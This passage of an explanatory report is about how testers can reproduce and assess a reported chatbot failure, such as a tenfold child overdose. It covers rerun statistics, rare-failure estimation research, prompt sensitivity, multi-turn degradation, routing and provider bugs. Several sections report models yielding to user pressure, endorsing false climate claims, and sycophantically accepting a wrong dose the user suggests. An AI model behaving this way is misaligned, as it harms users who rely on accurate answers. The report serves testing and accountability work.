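Finally, a tester can bias the result in either direction by choosing when to stop. A sceptic might run batches of ten and publish only the first batch without a failure. Even at a true failure rate of 10%, the sceptic has an 88% chance of getting a clean batch within five attempts. Somebody who believes the parent might instead keep asking until the overdose appears, then report one failure in however many tries it took. At a true rate of 2%, the rates reported this way would average about 8%. The tester can avoid both errors by fixing the number of reruns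 beforehand and reporting all of them. The count should exclude the parent's original answer, which people noticed only because it was a failure.

### Failures too rare to find by asking again

A failure with a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 reruns to find reliably, but a chatbot with many millions of users could still produce it every day. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such rates with far fewer samples.

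In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the highest failure rate among many similar prompts. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They measured the failure rate, which they call the elicitation probability, of each request in a sample of 100 to 1,000. They then used the ten highest rates to predict the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

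The prediction relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. They convert each failure rate p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the relationship between a score and the share of requests that exceed it is close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores, then extends the line to a larger n.

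The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest failure rate would exceed 50%. The method could help estimate the worst result among the thousands of ways parents might ask about a dose, if the sample resembled what parents really type, but it doesn't show how often one particular wording fails.

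In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by sending each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open models. With one answer per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. An AI grader judged the answers, and with so many samples its errors could account for part of the increase. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed.

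They then reached similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, using a technique called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample k answers from this altered version, and correct for the change:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Each answer x_i sampled from the altered model counts as hp/q failures, where h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, p is its probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000.

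Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used the same correction but changed the model's weights through further training. They tested events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where they could best check the answers, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough, with typical errors of up to about a factor of 16 in 95% of repeated runs on the smaller of the two models. Neither model had more than 2.6 billion parameters. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach that starts from one answer and repeatedly edits it, accepting or rejecting each edit. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, and it never produced one.

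Another method leaves the original model unaltered. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, it copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weight of each so that the final estimate stays unbiased. The paper tests this on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, according to a reference run of a million samples. With 14,336 samples, ordinary sampling would find no toxic story about 84% of the time. The new method's estimates averaged close to the true rate, but they varied between repetitions by more than the rate itself, and the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

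These methods can also fail in the same way as the journalist's test, by finding nothing and returning an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a way to score estimators that still works when an estimate is zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it. In its tests on very small models, the method with the least bias usually did best when both errors were penalized equally, but a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more.

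Almost all of this requires access to the model's weights or token probabilities. A provider has that access for its own chatbot, but an outsider testing it through the app can only keep rerunning the prompt.

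## How much did the failure depend on exact wording and on context the screenshot left out?

Missing context usually matters more than exact wording. Rewording a question without changing its meaning typically lowers a recent model's average accuracy by less than ten percentage points, although it can change the answer to an individual question. Earlier messages in the chat can lower accuracy far more, and a screenshot often leaves them out.

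### Changes in wording

Early experiments found large effects from changes that most people would barely notice. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, altered only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and the symbols that label the options. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The formats that helped one model were a poor guide to which would help another.

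Part of this may come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the permitted answers, rather than judging its written answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such methods exaggerate the effect of wording, because a model may express the right answer in a form that the scoring doesn't recognise. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 differently worded templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when they scored it by probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

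These figures are averages over many questions, while a reported failure concerns only one. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. On a set of very hard science questions, this share was 48%. The averages can still stay steady because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Some of these changes may not come from the wording, since Hua and colleagues collected only one answer per question for each template, at temperature 0, and rounding on the server can change answers even at that setting.

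*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for two commercial models on six multiple-choice tests. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each type.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
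| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Typos and spacing hurt both models' performance the most, so a tester who corrects the parent's spelling while retyping the dose question may remove the cause of the failure. The figures probably overstate the typical effect because they show the worst version in each group. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so some of the loss could be due to chance. Newer models have since replaced the two they tested.

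Letting a model reason before it answers helped only a little. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points to the most harmful word-level changes without reasoning and 2.4 with it. Several small changes together can do more harm than one. On one test, some pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by up to about 45%, and the result depended on which change came first.

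Researchers still disagree about how serious prompt sensitivity is. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes it as well documented, but one of the paper's most striking examples is a 45-point gap for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. Hua and colleagues make a good case that older scoring methods inflated estimates of average sensitivity. Even in their data, though, the answer to a particular question can depend on its wording, which is what matters for checking a report.

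The wording of an AI grader's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the instructions made verdicts less consistent on all four tasks it examined, by more than random sampling could explain, though on two of the tasks the effect may be too small to matter in practice. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether features such as length, layout and choice of verb could predict which rewordings matter, and none did better than chance. A tester who uses an AI grader should try several versions of its instructions and check whether the failure rate changes.

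A paraphrase can also change the question by accident. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same table of gene measurements with two similar prompts, one stressing statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. Each prompt gave stable results across reruns, but the models chose different genes for one prompt than for the other. The paper acknowledges that the change of emphasis may have altered the task itself. Similarly, a parent who asks for "the most I can give" is asking for the maximum dose, which may differ from the usual one.

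Some phrases affect a model's answer because of what they ask for, and rewording them makes little difference. *SyPS* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user. On one set of questions, adding a request for reassurance raised the sycophancy score by 0.22, and two paraphrases of the request raised it by an average of 0.20. If the parent suggested a dose and asked the chatbot to confirm it, every paraphrase should keep that request.

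### Earlier messages

A screenshot of only the last question and answer can hide earlier messages in which the user steered the model towards that answer. The parent might have uploaded a leaflet for a weaker version of the medicine, or asked the chatbot to play a careless doctor in a story.

Even a screenshot of the whole chat can leave out instructions the chatbot was given. ChatGPT users can group chats into projects and give each project its own instructions. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* gives the example of telling the chatbot to act as a marketing mentor. Users enter these instructions in the project's settings, so they don't appear among the messages.

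Earlier messages can cause trouble even when nobody misleads the model. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that each fitted in one message and split them into short pieces. One was a word problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, the first message asks how long he will take, and each later message adds one fact, such as how fast the snowballs melt. They ran each task ten times on each of 15 models.

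Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the reworded facts one at a time than when they received the original single message. When they received the same reworded facts as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score. Most of the drop therefore came from spreading the information over a conversation rather than from the rewording. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a task into just two messages made the results less reliable.

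Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess at missing facts, answer too early, and then rely on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the facts at the end only partly fixes this. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 out of 100 when it received a list of all the facts in a new chat, but 77 when the list came at the end of a conversation that had already revealed them one by one. A screenshot of that final message would look like a complete question, and a tester who sent it in a new chat would be less likely to see the failure.

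The same conversation can also turn out very differently between runs. For a given task, the gap between a model's good runs and its bad ones averaged about 50 points. Setting the temperature to 0 nearly removed this gap for GPT-4o when the whole task came in one message, but left around 30 points in conversations. So even a tester who has all the missing messages will need many reruns.

Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same kind of split tasks and measured losses of about 14 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for xAI's Grok 4.5, compared with 19 for GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the loss remains when the system looks up documents before answering. Training may reduce the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to reach,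 in conversations, 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

Laban and colleagues attribute models getting lost in multi-turn conversation to the models' unreliability, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Under either explanation, a tester needs the earlier messages to reproduce the failure.

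*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of medical questions from real patients, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the earlier messages might not have caused all of this drop.

### Pressure from the user

A user can also talk a model out of a correct answer. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London released a study of how well AI models explain climate science. *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News article republished by Global Issues, reports that the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and then by presenting invented evidence. Every model gave way on at least some answers.

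Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this pressure. Some models even endorsed the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that every model did so, but UN News reports that only some did.

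About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, so the part missing from a screenshot could be a single short message from the user saying the answer is wrong. The figure leaves out answers that never changed, so it doesn't measure how often models gave in when challenged.

Models may be easier to sway after they decline to answer than after they answer correctly. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical multiple-choice questions. They first offered the right answer and one wrong one, then suggested another wrong answer in each new message. On a set of difficult real cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy was only 2.3 points lower in this format than when it saw all the options at once.

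Guo and colleagues then removed the right answer, so the model should have kept choosing "none of the above". GPT-5.2 did so 29.5 percentage points less often than when it saw all the options at once. In the dose example, a chatbot might rightly say that it can't calculate the dose without knowing the medicine's strength, then accept a wrong dose that the parent suggests. If the screenshot shows only the last reply, the chatbot seems to have recommended the dose unprompted.

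### What each form of evidence preserves

A screenshot shows only the visible part of the chat, sometimes including the model's name, and it may not distinguish one space from two. The tester also has to retype the prompt or extract it with software, and either can introduce errors.

Copied text is better than a screenshot for rerunning a prompt because it keeps the exact characters, including typos. But it usually loses images and attached files, and anyone can edit it without leaving a trace.

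A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the provider's website, so it is harder to fake than a screenshot. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the copy can include the conversation history, supported images and uploaded files. However, the user can limit the link to a single response, which hides context just as cropping a screenshot does. A link from a personal account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link, and stops working if the user deletes the link, the conversation or the account. Links from a company or university workspace open only for members of that workspace.

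OpenAI says that links to scheduled tasks leave out saved memories and custom instructions, but does not say whether links to conversations do the same. The tester should ask the reporter for their saved memories and custom instructions, since either could affect the answer. The tester can also open a conversation link and continue it in a separate chat in their own account. This makes it easy to ask another question with the earlier messages in place, but the new answer may depend on the tester's own settings.

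A full export of the user's account data includes their chat history, so it should show whether the conversation started earlier than the screenshot suggests. Exports from personal ChatGPT accounts also list the title and identifier of each shared conversation, so a tester can match a link to the chat it came from. ChatGPT Business workspaces don't offer exports. The user could alter the file after downloading it, and it also contains private chats unrelated to the failure.

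### The "Russian troll" hoax

Sometimes the model never produced the reported output. On June 18, 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from ChatGPT. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue in support of Donald Trump and a notice that the user's credits for GPT-4o had run out. Many people took it as proof that a Russian propagandist was using ChatGPT to run the account. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) explains why the company concluded that the message could not have come from its models.

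Some of the evidence was in the message itself. It looked like JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, but it broke the format's rules and gave the wrong name for the model. A real error message would be unlikely to contain either mistake.

OpenAI also found an account on its own service linked to the X account. Its models had generated earlier posts for the X account, mostly argumentative replies on subjects ranging from motorcycles to whether the world is flat. The error message did not come from the models, and someone appears to have made it by hand. The activity probably originated in the United States.

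An outsider could check the message's format and the model's name, but only OpenAI could check what its models had written for the linked account. The mistakes in the message are strong evidence that it wasn't a real error from OpenAI's software, but a chatbot could still have written it, because a chatbot can produce broken JSON if a user asks for it. To rule that out, OpenAI had to rely on its own investigation, and it does not explain how it linked the two accounts. An ordinary answer like the one about the child's dose has no strict format, so a forger would have fewer chances to make a visible mistake.

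Real output can also appear alongside invented text. Another of the X account's posts contained an insult that OpenAI's models had not written and someone or something had apparently added before the post went up. A tester who finds the conversation behind a screenshot should therefore compare the two texts word for word.

### Testing the wording and the missing context

The tester should first run the exact prompt, with its typos and line breaks intact, in new chats as many times as the suspected failure rate requires.

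The next step is to try paraphrases that keep the meaning. Sending many paraphrases once each is more useful than sending one paraphrase many times, for the same reason that reruns should be spread over several accounts. If only a few wordings trigger the overdose, a single paraphrase will probably miss them. The tester can then rerun any paraphrase that triggered the overdose to measure how often it does so.

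The last step is to restore the missing messages. Through an API, the tester can often send the recorded conversation, including the chatbot's earlier replies, and have the model write only the final answer. Retyping the user's messages into the app is less exact because the model writes new replies, which may take the conversation in a different direction. But the app may behave differently from the API, so it is worth trying both.

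If the failure returns, the tester can look for the message that caused it. Li and colleagues did this with failed conversations by replacing one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and resending the user's remaining messages. Among 157 conversations where the final answer was either right or wrong, 48% had at least one reply whose replacement turned the failure into a success.

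Some of those answers might have improved by chance when the model wrote them again. Li and colleagues therefore replayed 40 conversations from one model with and without the replacements. Replaying with the replacements raised the average score by about 8 points more than replaying without them. A tester needs the same comparison, with several reruns of both the original and the edited conversation.

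The table shows what different results suggest, provided that the differences are too large to be chance.

| Exact prompt alone | Paraphrases | Missing messages restored | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fail about as often | Fails about as often | The system handles this question badly, whatever the wording |
| Fails | Rarely or never fail | Fails about as often | The failure depends on particular words, typos or formatting |
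| Rarely or never fails | Fail more often | Either result | The published wording is safer than others, perhaps because the provider fixed only that prompt |
| Rarely or never fails | Rarely or never fail | Fails more often | The earlier messages helped to cause the failure |
| No failures | No failures | No failures | The failure may be rare, may need other conditions, may no longer occur, or may be invented |

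If the failure recurs only when the earlier messages are included, the tester should read them before deciding what the failure means. If the parent had asked for a deliberately wrong dose, the chatbot was following an instruction, but if the parent had only mentioned an adult's dose, the chatbot made a dangerous mistake that other parents could encounter.

Messages missing from the screenshot should come from the reporter's record. A tester who has to guess them should write down the guesses before testing and report every one tried. All 15 models in the UNESCO and University College London study abandoned some correct answers under pressure, so a tester who keeps adding pressure can probably get many chatbots to say something false. A failure produced with guessed messages shows that the system can fail that way, but not that the reporter's conversation contained similar messages.

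## Why can two people using the same chatbot on the same day get different answers?

Two people can type the same question on the same day and reach different models, with different settings and different hidden text around the question. Some of these differences come from the users' accounts, and others from the provider, which may be testing a change on a few users or may have a fault on some of its servers. A tester can often find the cause by changing one condition at a time and comparing failure rates, but some differences are invisible from outside.

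### Memory and custom instructions

Saved memories and custom instructions can add far more text to the prompt than the user typed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), most paying users have been able to save up to 5,000 characters of custom instructions since July 15, 2026, up from 1,500. If the parent has saved an instruction to keep answers short and leave out explanations, and the journalist has not, the model may give the parent a dose without first working through the calculation.

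Personalization can differ between one person's devices. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened personalization in May 2026 for Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, and left other plans for later. For a while, a subscriber could have got a more personal answer on a laptop than on a phone.

Asking other people if they see the same thing is a weak test of whether memory is responsible. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, from August 2026, Graham Barlow describes a chat about a television series in which ChatGPT swore without being asked to. His colleagues had noticed the swearing too, and a search turned up two Reddit threads about it, so a memory stored in Barlow's account is unlikely to be the whole cause. But nobody counted the users who had seen no swearing, and those who had seen it may have had something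 else in common, such as using similar language themselves, as Barlow had when he typed "God damn" earlier in the same chat.

A temporary chat is a better test because the account, plan and region stay the same. By default, ChatGPT's temporary chats use no memory, custom instructions or plugins, but since August 27, 2026, users have been able to turn on personalization when they start one, so the parent should check that it is off. The parent could alternate between ordinary new chats and non-personalized temporary ones. If the overdose appears clearly more often in the ordinary chats, something stored in the account probably contributes to it. The parent can then switch off memory and custom instructions separately to see whether either is responsible.

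A fresh account is less useful for this purpose because, besides having no memories, it may have a different plan and usage allowance and be included in different provider experiments. It can show whether the failure affects other users, but not why it affects the parent. Timing also matters, because OpenAI warns that a change to the memory setting of a project, a group of related chats, may take a few hours to work.

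### Routing between models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The *GPT-5 system card* says the router based its choice on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". A user who added those words could therefore have reached a different model from a user who left them out. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so its choices could change even while both models stayed the same.

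The router soon failed. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the router had broken for part of a day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Someone who tried GPT-5 during the fault and someone who tried it after the repair could have formed opposite opinions of it.

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing another kind of routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that messages on sensitive or emotional topics might go to a model better suited to them (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary and applied to single messages. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* notes that users couldn't turn it off and couldn't easily tell when it happened. A frightened parent who mentioned a crying child might have reached a different model from a journalist who typed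 only the question about the dose.

OpenAI has since replaced much of this automatic routing with users' own choices. On December 11, 2025, it stopped sending some questions from users of the free plan and Go, a cheaper paid plan, to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In August 2026, it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to set how much the model thinks before it answers.

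Some automatic switching remains. The December 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a ChatGPT Business setting that controls whether the system adds extra thinking when the user has chosen Instant, the fastest level. According to the October version, Instant no longer switches to a higher level on Plus and Pro, even if the user asks it to "think harder", but ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* describes a setting from the time of GPT-5.5 that let company administrators send automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model.

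To test for routing, the tester should select a named model and thinking level, do a batch of reruns, and repeat it at every other level the parent could have used. If the overdose appears only at Instant, the parent and the journalist may have had the slider in different positions. Safety routing is harder to isolate because the user can't select it. The tester can compare the parent's full message with a version that leaves out the emotional sentences, although this changes the wording as well as the route.

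### Plan limits

The models and settings available to users depend on what they pay. In early December 2026, Plus subscribers could choose Medium or High thinking but not Extra High, which was available to Pro subscribers. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reports an OpenAI announcement that free users would get GPT-6 Luna from October 8. Two months later, OpenAI's help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them, so a tester can't rely on either source to tell which model a free user reached.

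Two people on the same plan can also get different models if one of them has reached a message limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go users could send 160 messages every three hours before their chats switched to a smaller "mini" version. When OpenAI replaced the mini model on July 6, 2026, it said the new one would not appear in the model menu.

Limits like these can spoil a careful test. The 149 reruns needed to find a failure that occurs 2% of the time would have fitted, just barely, within the allowance. But if a tester had sent 400 prompts within three hours to compare two dates, 240 of them would have gone to the mini model. If the mini model never gave the overdose, the overall failure rate would have fallen from 2% to 0.8%, and the tester might have mistaken this drop for a repair.

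Free and Go users now have unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, but thinking and the most capable models are still limited. On the $200 plan, for example, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro automatically gets GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. The tester should number and time every rerun, then compare the failure rate early in the allowance with the rate after it runs out. When testing only the main model, it is simpler to stop well short of the limit and continue after it resets.

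### Staged rollouts and A/B tests

A staged rollout can leave users with different versions for hours or days. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, the rollout could take 24 hours to reach everyone, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). GPT-6 reached paying users' ordinary chats on October 7 and began reaching free users' chats the next day. Even two Plus subscribers with access to GPT-6 could have been using different models, because OpenAI moved users who had chosen "Latest" to GPT-6 and kept those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol on that model.

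To test whether a rollout explains a difference, the parent and the journalist can run the same batch of prompts in the same hour, then repeat this after the rollout has finished, without changing their settings in between. If their failure rates differ at first and then converge, the rollout is a likely cause.

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different groups of users so that the provider can compare the results. In April 2026, some visitors to Anthropic's pricing page saw that the $20 plan no longer included Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Its head of growth later explained that this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). The test changed the offer rather than the model's answers, but a provider can test a system prompt or a model in the same way.

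Outsiders would struggle to detect such a test by opening new accounts. If 2% of accounts are in the test group, a tester needs 149 new accounts for a 95% chance of including one from the group. The parent's account is much more useful because it may still be in the group. If the overdose keeps appearing on that account with memory off, but never appears in many reruns from other accounts on the same plan, an experiment or a fault tied to that account is a serious possibility.

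### Region and language

Some features work only in certain countries. In July 2026 OpenAI began letting adults in the United States connect medical records to ChatGPT and ask questions based on them. An American parent might get an answer that takes a child's other medicines into account, an option British parents don't have. The free limits for GPT-5.5 also varied by market, so ChatGPT could switch free users to another model sooner in one country than in another.

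A virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, may not be enough to test whether country affects the answers. For instance, OpenAI decides who can use ChatGPT on WhatsApp by the country code of the phone number, which a VPN doesn't change. A better test is to ask someone in the second country to run the prompt with the same plan, model and settings, with memory off. Country isn't the first cause to suspect, though, since Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that it had little to do with how stable the answers were.

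Small tests in *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* suggest that language may matter more. To check this, one person can alternate between both versions of the question on the same account, after a bilingual reader has confirmed that they mean the same thing. The dose question needs this check because liquid painkillers come in different strengths in different countries, so two answers with different numbers of millilitres could both be right.

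### App, API and hosting company

An app and an API can share a model's name but run different systems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a combination of reasoning models, non-reasoning models and a router. Developers using the API choose a model and a reasoning setting directly. Updates can also apply to only one product. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes an August 2026 update meant to make the model more factually reliable in ordinary chats. The update did not apply to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

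A tester can send the same prompt alternately to the app and the API, using the closest available model and thinking level. If only the app fails, the cause is probably the software or instructions around the model, although the app and the API may also run different snapshots of the model.

Other companies may also host a developer's model. Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, and Google offers it through Vertex AI. During a routing fault in 2025, up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. If requests were misrouted independently, a tester would have needed 18 requests in that worst hour for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server, and about 1,700 at Bedrock's peak rate. A tester can isolate the host's effect by sending the same prompt to the same snapshot through both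 services, alternating between them.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

The routing fault was one of three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains the bugs and why the company took weeks to notice them.

On August 5, some Sonnet 4 requests began going to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read up to a million tokens. At first this affected only 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. The share of requests affected peaked at 16% two days later.

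About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to a wrong server. Even at the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, a user who sent 45 messages would have had about a 30% chance of at least one going to a wrong server, if each message was routed independently.

The messages weren't independent because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. Some users therefore got one poor answer after another while others had no trouble. Stickiness also made the fault harder to find by asking repeatedly, because reruns that all went to the same server gave little more evidence than a single run.

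A second bug began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users might find a Thai word in the answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in code. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The last bug was in how the TPU servers ranked possible tokens before picking one. To save time, they used an approximate method that sometimes dropped the most probable token. A December 2024 fix for a related rounding problem had hidden this bug until late August, when Anthropic removed the fix because it believed it had solved the underlying problem. In the dose question, dropping the most probable token would remove the correct figure and leave the tenfold overdose.

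This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4, but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4 after an extensive investigation. It reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. Since even the company that runs the servers can fail to reproduce a suspected fault, a journalist's failure to reproduce one from a phone is weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist.

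Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the bugs. It normally ran standard tests, tried changes on small groups first, and had engineers make spot checks. But the tests were noisy, and Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so the scores didn't reflect the problems users described. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those users hadn't submitted as feedback. Because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them to that day's routine change.

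Many users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately serving worse answers at busy times. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check that denial, but the bugs the company describes are enough to explain reports that seemed to contradict each other.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code again complained that it had become worse. This time the cause was in the software around the models, and the models and servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which also affected two related products but not the API.

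| Change | In effect | Models | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who kept the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| System-prompt line limiting length | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those using these models in Claude Code |

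Suppose two programmers used Opus 4.6 on March 30. One had set the effort to high and worked without a break, so neither of the changes then in effect affected them. The other kept the default effort, so the model reasoned less at each step. They also came back to an old session after lunch, and the model kept losing track of its earlier reasoning. A sceptic who sent the same model a request through the API would have seen neither problem.

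Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, results were only slightly worse at medium effort. Users saw an on-screen message about the change and could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default after complaints, and now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

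The bug came from an attempt to make old sessions quicker to resume. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working without access to the reasoning behind its earlier decisions, so it became forgetful and repetitive. How badly the bug affected users therefore depended on how often they returned to idle sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, singled out this bug because he works mostly in sessions that he has left idle.

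Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments meant they were using a slightly different product from the people who had reported it. One experiment ran on the company's servers and applied only to employees. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

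The system-prompt line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them the line lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic then removed the line. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who found similar instructions still in place afterwards and got better results by countering them. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one user's improvement is weak evidence without a controlled comparison.

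### The AMD analysis and the users who felt disbelieved

Before Anthropic published its explanation, one user tried to prove the decline with data. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, posted a report on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* says the report drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. The analysis covered 6,852 session logs from January to March, with 234,760 tool uses and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

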